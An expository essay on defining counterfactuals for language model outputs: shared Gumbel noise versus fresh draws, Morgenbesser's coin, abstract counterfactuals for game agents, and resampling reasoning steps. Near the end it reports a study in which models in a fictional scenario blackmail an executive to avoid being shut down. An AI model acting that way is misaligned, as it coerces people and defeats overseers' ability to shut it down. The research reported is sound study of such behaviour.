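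He says Gumbel noise fits neither reading. It makes the model deterministic, as on the literal reading, but its users also assume they can replace the sampler and still have the same model, which makes sense only on the intended reading.

This objection is stronger against Ravfogel and colleagues than against Chatzi and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that may never have existed, while Chatzi and colleagues' equations describe the program that wrote the text, except that they treat the random number generator's output as truly random. Beckers also calls the literal method impossible in practice because a language model keeps no record of its computation, but Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's states, which are the part of that record the method needs.

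A recorded seed raises another problem for Beckers. It is a cause of the output, and people can observe and change it, so by his own condition a causally complete model should include it. Once the seed is in the graph, his rule gives the opposite result. The seed has no parents that depend on the prompt, so step 1 holds it at its actual value, and the counterfactual output is what that seed would have produced from the new prompt. The two sides can therefore agree on the rule while disagreeing about whether the random number belongs to the system they are describing.

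Beckers answers that a random number generator is an implementation detail. That is a good answer for questions about the model, which can run on many machines with different samplers, but it is less convincing for questions about one event. For example, an investigator might want to know whether a warning in the prompt would have stopped a chatbot from giving somebody dangerous advice. If the server logged the seed, rerunning the same program with the warning and that seed shows what that machine would have produced, while runs with fresh seeds show only how often the warning helps.

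### The coin and the bet

Philosophers have debated a similar case for decades. In the version in Yael Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* (2021), a man called Lucky declines to bet on heads before someone tosses a fair coin. The outcome is pure chance, and Lucky has no influence on it. The coin lands heads. Most philosophers accept that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won. *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism* (Phillips, 2007) adds a traveler who misses a plane that then crashes because of chance events. The traveler seems right to say, "If I had caught that plane, I would probably be dead."

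Both judgments hold the chance event fixed, which is a problem for theories that take the probability of a counterfactual from the chances beforehand. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* discusses one such principle, named after the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Roughly, the principle is that we should believe a counterfactual to the degree that we expect its second half to be likely given the first. Just before the toss, the chance of heads was 50% whether or not Lucky bet, so by this principle we should be only 50% confident that he would have won. In *Out of the Closet*, Ahmed explains that such cases appear to refute the suppositional theory, an attractively simple account of how much to believe a counterfactual.

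Lewis's theory doesn't easily settle the matter either. According to *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, Lewis at first limited his standards of similarity to deterministic worlds. In a world with chance, events can usually return to matching the actual ones without breaking any law, so his standards failed there. He returned to the problem in 1986.

The majority view also has critics. Loewenstein argues that we have good reason to doubt that Lucky would have won. Goodsell (2022), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that people are wrong to infer that an event would have stayed the same just because the change wouldn't have caused it to differ.

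Even if the majority is right about Lucky, the coin example doesn't straightforwardly support shared noise. Lucky's bet has no effect on the coin, whereas a prompt changes the probability of every token that follows. On the intended reading, choosing a token is the toss, and changing the prompt means tossing a different coin. Under Beckers's rule, the majority is right about Lucky because the bet isn't a parent of the coin, but the model must still sample new tokens after a new prompt.

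On the literal reading, the random number is the better match for the coin. The prompt usually doesn't affect it, so the majority view suggests keeping the same number. But if the seed is the time of execution, a longer prompt would have taken longer to type and led to a different seed.

### Changes to a word or to the model

Beckers's paper on language models covers only changes to the prompt, but his general rule allows a change to any variable. If someone replaces "blue" with "purple" in the middle of a reply, the earlier tokens keep the same parents, so they are certain to stay the same. The later tokens all have a changed parent and need fresh draws. Applying the rule therefore means swapping the word and letting the model continue, which is the method that Chatzi and colleagues reject. In the fresh continuation of their story about the ship's captain, Maeve meets a sea goddess, who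 vanishes and leaves behind a carved box. On Beckers's theory, the original story might well have gone that way if the captain had been called Maeve.

If we count the model's weights as parents of every token, editing the weights also calls for a fresh draw of the whole text. But the result can depend on how much of the network the graph includes. Chatzi's and Ravfogel's graphs contain a variable for the probabilities or logits between the earlier text and the next token. If an edit leaves the logits unchanged, that variable stays the same, so Beckers's rule would keep the token.

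Beckers describes a model with 1,000 equally likely outputs under either of two prompts. His graph has an arrow straight from prompt to output, so the original output has a probability of only 0.1% under the other prompt. If we add the probabilities as a variable between the prompt and the output, the output's only parent stays the same when the prompt changes, so the original output becomes certain. Beckers leaves this step out because it is deterministic and, in his view, of no concern. In practice, a new prompt nearly always changes the logits at least slightly, so this problem rarely arises for the simple semantics. It is still odd that a barely measurable change in the logits should leave the original text to chance when no change would make it certain.

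### What becomes of "this sentence"

Under the simple semantics, all the sentences that a model writes from one prompt have the same counterfactuals. Asking what "this sentence" would have been under another prompt means asking what the model tends to write from that prompt. The answer might be that the text would have had a 30% chance of mentioning Rome, whichever sentence the model actually wrote from the original prompt.

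Shared noise is meant to show which words in a given text would have survived an edit to the model, and this is the best argument for using it. Running the original and edited models many times with fresh noise shows how the edit changed what the model tends to write, but not its effect on a particular text. Ravfogel and colleagues want to see that effect, and they point out that evaluating an edit is difficult without pairs of texts that differ only because of it.

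Chatzi and colleagues also have practical uses in mind, such as for a user who likes most of a reply and may want to change a few words while keeping the rest similar. Researchers could change one part of an output to see how much the final conclusion depends on it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* also justifies its choice of Gumbel noise by the closeness of the results.

Beckers claims that both groups justify their method entirely by its usefulness in keeping counterfactuals stable. Beckers overlooks both the argument from Thurstone's theory of choice and Chatzi and colleagues' reason for specifying a sampler at all, which is that the probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual.

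### Closeness as an option

Beckers doesn't object to counterfactuals that stay close to the original. He wants people to treat closeness as an extra requirement that suits some purposes. In his framework, they add it with a selection function $S$, which lists the values that a variable may take in the counterfactual. The new probabilities are the ordinary ones, restricted to that list:

$$P_S(X \mid pa^*) = P\big(X \mid pa^*,\ X \in S(x, pa, pa^*)\big),$$

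where $x$ and $pa$ are the actual values of the variable and its parents, and $pa^*$ are the parents' new values. An unrestricted list gives the simple semantics. A list of the outcomes that counterfactual stability allows gives the stable version that he proposes in place of Gumbel-max.

This version satisfies stability, but it can fail to keep a text close to the original. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that the model originally chose *a*, and that a tiny change to the prompt makes the probabilities 0.49, 0.31 and 0.2. Because the probability of *a* fell relative to the other two, stability allows a switch to either of them. Beckers's version then keeps *a* with a probability of 49%, the same as a fresh draw. Gumbel-max, which shares the noise between the two draws, keeps it with a probability of 98%. Over a few dozen tokens, Beckers's version would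 lose nearly all resemblance to the original text, even though the model's behavior has hardly changed.

They may not always want it. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output, and Beckers argues that a preference for similar outputs makes such changes needlessly hard to find. For this purpose, he suggests a selection function that admits an output $y'$ only if

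$$\frac{d(y', y)}{d(x^*, x)} \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P(y \mid x) \le P(y' \mid x^*),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two texts and $\epsilon$ is a threshold above 1. The output must change by more than the prompt did, and it must be at least as likely under the new prompt as the original output was under the old one. Since this function admits only different outputs, getting one is no evidence that the new prompt made the difference.

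In an invented example, a model approves a loan application 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time if the prompt gives a lower income. In this case, it approved the original application. With fresh draws, the lower income leads to a rejection 70% of the time. With shared noise and a stable rule, the figure is 50%, because half of the draws that led to approval still do. A researcher who accepts an explanation only when the answer changes in at least 60% of cases would therefore miss the role of income when using shared noise, as Beckers fears. But with fresh draws, the model rejects the application 40% of the time even with the original income. A researcher who uses fresh draws also has to rerun the original prompt, and can attribute only the 30-percentage-point difference to the lower income.

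## Should the words stay the same, or the meaning?

Shared Gumbel noise keeps a counterfactual close to the original by favoring the same tokens in the same positions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that this is often the wrong kind of closeness for an agent, a language model whose output triggers actions in a game, a computer system or the world.

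Their main example is a text adventure. A character controlled by a language model meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The model outputs "2", so the character hides. The counterfactual question is what the character would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Carrying over the token "2" makes the character more likely to face the lion, even though we have only seen it hide from a bear.

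### Why token noise favors the observed token

Inferred noise favors the observed token, and the token keeps this advantage in the new scene, whatever it means there. A theorem in *Waste Not, Want Not* by de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) shows how large the advantage is. If token $k$ has probability $p_k$ in the first setting and $q_k$ in the second, and both draws use the same Gumbel noise, then

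$$P(k \text{ both times}) = \frac{p_k q_k}{p_k q_k + \sum_{i \neq k} \max(p_i q_k,\ q_i p_k)}.$$

Dividing this by $p_k$ gives the probability of $k$ in the second setting, given that it appeared in the first. The denominator is at most $1 - (1-p_k)(1-q_k)$, which is below 1 unless $p_k$ or $q_k$ is 1. So this conditional probability is higher than $q_k$, the probability in a fresh draw, whenever $p_k$ and $q_k$ are both strictly between 0 and 1.

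With some invented probabilities, the example looks like this:

| Option | In the woods | Probability | In the jungle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear | 10% | Cautious | 40% |
| 2 | Hide | 60% | Face the lion | 20% |
| 3 | Run away | 30% | Cautious | 40% |

Under the token method, a character that has hidden from the bear would have had a $0.2/(0.12 + 0.24 + 0.24)$, or 33%, chance of facing the lion, compared with 20% in a fresh draw.

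### Misaligned and missing noise

One extra token can also misalign the noise for every later word, as in the example where the koalas move to New Zealand. De Mijolla and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to make models answer rephrased questions consistently. Two similar answers often use the same words in different places, so noise tied to positions doesn't link them.

Their remedy is to reuse the noise. After choosing each token, the sampler gives that token a new noise value and keeps the values of all the others, rescaled to correct for the fact that they were not chosen. A token that was nearly chosen therefore tends to remain a strong candidate at the next position. They prove that each answer, taken alone, still has its ordinary probability.

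They asked each model 300 questions and rephrased versions of them, then scored how similar in meaning the answers were. Mistral 7B scored 72.0 with fresh noise, 78.6 with shared noise tied to positions and 80.9 with recycling. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the scores were 85.6, 86.8 and 87.4. But the method draws its noise in advance and has no procedure for inferring it from an existing text. It wouldn't help with the lion either, because the noise is still tied to the token "2".

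Noise can also be missing. If the woods offer three options and the jungle four, the original choice contains no information about the noise for the fourth. When Pona and colleagues apply the token method to games, they fill such gaps with zeros and drop surplus values when the new scene has fewer options. Using zero puts the added option at a disadvantage, because about 63% of Gumbel draws are higher and an unlikely option can win only with a high draw. Drawing fresh noise for the new option would be fairer to the token method, but it still wouldn't show which of the four options corresponds to hiding.

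### Carrying over a feature of the action

Pona and colleagues add a variable $Y$ for some high-level feature of the action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. They call this variable an abstraction. It depends on the scene as well as the action, so option 2 can be cautious in the woods and courageous in the jungle. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the feature from the original scene $s$ and the observed value $y$ (here, "cautious"), ignoring which token the model chose.
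2. Use that noise in the new scene $s'$ to find the probability of each value $y'$ of the feature.
3. Map the feature back to actions. For each value $y'$, reweight the model's ordinary action probabilities by how well each action fits that value:

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid a', s')\, P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

Averaging these over the probabilities from step 2 gives the counterfactual distribution of actions.

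In the example, the character has a 90% chance of being cautious in the woods and an 80% chance in the jungle. With only two values, every stable rule gives the same result, which is that a character that was cautious with the bear would have had a 0.8/0.9, or 89%, chance of being cautious with the lion. Step 3 divides this equally between options 1 and 3. The chance of facing the lion is 11%, compared with 33% under the token method. One can estimate all these probabilities by sampling, without access to the model's logits.

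Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals are consistent with ordinary runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{U_Y}\big[P_{A'}(a' \mid s')\big] = P_A(a' \mid s'),$$

where the average is over all the noise $U_Y$ that the feature could have had. In the example, 11% of characters that are cautious with the bear would face the lion, and so would all of those that are courageous. Together they make up 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1, or 20%, the same as in fresh runs. This is a reasonable thing to require, but fresh draws meet it too, so it is no evidence that the feature should carry over.

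Even when we work with features, we still have to choose a sampling rule. The probabilities alone are consistent with any chance of facing the lion from 11% to 22%. If the noise in the two scenes were independent, as Beckers prefers, the chance would be 20%.

It is also unclear where the noise enters. The published equations place it in the step that assigns a feature to an action, but in the games the scene and the action completely determine the feature. Noise in that step would therefore have no effect, and we could learn nothing about the next scene from a cautious choice in this one. The reported results make sense only if the noise applies to the whole process that produces the feature, including the choice of action, as I assumed in the calculation above.

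### Games, biographies and Reddit comments

The games come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for behavior such as deception and physical harm. The agent was OLMo-1B, a small open model. In one case, it had chosen option 0, which caused physical harm. In a different scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the harmful options, while the token method raised the probability of option 0. Pona and colleagues show only a few such cases, enough to illustrate the problem but not to estimate how common it is.

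For biographies, they repeated the gender steering that Ravfogel and colleagues had applied to GPT2-XL, which sometimes changed a person's profession. This time they carried over the profession, using a classifier that chooses among 28 of them. For Reddit comments from a dataset called GoEmotions, they replaced the last token of the prompt with the model's most likely alternative and carried over the emotion. The table shows how often the most probable value of the feature differed from the original:

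| Texts and model | Source of the feature | Abstract method | Token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 biographies, GPT2-XL | Human labels | 4% | 40% |
| 250 biographies, GPT2-XL | Another language model | 12% | 38% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Human labels | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Another language model | 27% | 54% |
| Reddit comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Human labels | 5% | 37% |
| Reddit comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Another language model | 41% | 67% |

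The abstract method's rates are low largely because the same classifier steers the method and scores its results. One could reach 0% by sampling from the steered model and discarding every biography with a different profession. A second measure, how often the original profession became more likely than in a fresh run, has the same weakness. It was 98% for the abstract method and 59% for the token method.

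A third measure compares the counterfactuals of one original with each other. The abstract method produced more similar counterfactuals in 72% to 82% of cases, but this doesn't show that they resembled the original. The method seems to have preserved the effect of the steering, since the mix of male and female pronouns was similar under both methods.

A counterfactual can keep a single feature of a text and preserve little else, as one sample biography shows. The original is about a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website and a think tank. In the token method's version, she earns a law degree and the classifier labels her an attorney, although she also edits a weekly column. The abstract method's version keeps her as a journalist but omits the website and the think tank.

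### Who chooses the feature?

Whether 4% is better than 40% depends on whether the profession should have stayed the same. If steering makes surgeons rarer in the model's biographies, the consistency result implies that some surgeons must change profession. Choosing the feature also means deciding what the edit may change, like deciding whether Feder's complaint about Congress should become one about Parliament.

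Even the bear example depends on this choice. If the feature were whether the character stays put or moves, a character that hides from the bear could be *more* likely to stand and face the lion.

Pona and colleagues want a feature fine enough to capture important differences but coarse enough to interpret easily, and they rely on experts to find the balance. When no expert is available, they have GPT-4o mini read texts from before and after the edit, propose a list of topics and assign each text to one. As the table shows, this still beats the token method, but by much less on the Reddit comments. The choice of how coarse to make the feature also remains, and now depends on GPT-4o mini and its instructions.

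Beckers suggests that researchers could use his framework to define other kinds of closeness. For example, his selection function could allow only cautious actions, so the character would never face the lion. This is simpler than inferring noise for a feature, but it would keep the character cautious no matter how unlikely caution became in the new scene.

### Counterfactuals for agents

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* uses closeness in both wording and meaning. Its method replays token noise to generate reports from an agent that manages a mobile network, but evaluates them by meaning. After calibration on earlier cases, the method produces a set of reports that has a chosen high probability of including at least one close in meaning to the true counterfactual.

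The researchers could check this because they ran the network in an emulator and defined the true counterfactual as a rerun with the same random seed. In 100 tests, the average error in the network's data speeds was 0.15 with inferred noise and 0.28 with a fresh run. This is good evidence that the method recovers useful information about the network's conditions, but not that fresh draws are the wrong definition, because the researchers assumed from the start that the seed should stay the same.

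Developers often want to know which of an agent's steps caused a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, redraws one step and lets the agent continue from there. This also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear important just because the agent gets another chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. Using the same noise in the original run and the replay could isolate a step's direct effect, but Shah notes that this is hard once their contexts have diverged.

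He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that earlier work with Gumbel noise generally assumes a fixed set of actions, which coding agents don't have. In 499 attempts to find the files relevant to a software problem, the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of replays.

### Changing the meaning of a reasoning step

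Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers test the importance of a sentence in that reasoning by changing its meaning. In a common method introduced by *Thought Anchors* (2025), researchers cut the reasoning off before the sentence, have the model generate the rest 100 times, and look at the answers in runs where the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one.

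But a model may bring up the same idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer appears. They studied four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Sentences about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed what the models did. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Part of that difference may come from how the runs were selected, since runs that never mention a plan for blackmail are less likely to end in it.

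Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, but sentences with the intended meaning that the model had itself generated at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. Sentences that express the same general idea can therefore have very different effects. This is a reason for caution about tests such as *Project Ariadne* (2026), which replaces a step with one written to contradict it.

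*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. At one step, the model writes that it may have made an error in the setup, and at a later step, that it may have misplaced point A. The first step has no effect on the probability of the model's eventual answer, while the second raises it from about 52% to 94%. A feature such as "checks its own work" would treat the two steps as the same.

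They measure a step's importance by its advantage,

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the eventual answer from the text so far and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability once step $a$ has been added. This avoids having to find runs with a different meaning, which are scarce when the model nearly always writes the same thing. But a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage, if the model would have worked it out anyway.

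Redundancy complicates the comparison here too, as it did with the two rocks and the bottle. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that deleted or paraphrased a reasoning step. In the vast majority of cases, neither change meaningfully affected whether the model could reach the correct answer, because it could recover from the other steps. Deletion generally changed the later activations more than paraphrasing did, which suggests that a step's meaning matters to the model beyond its exact words.

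All these tests require restarting a model from the middle of a text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, ran each replay twice with the same random seeds, at points where the model had nearly chosen another token. The two runs disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates of whether the chosen token had helped or hurt. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the software groups its calculations, caused the disagreement, and a version that avoids them eliminated it. Averages over many tokens were largely unaffected, but a claim about one token in one text could change from one replay to the next.
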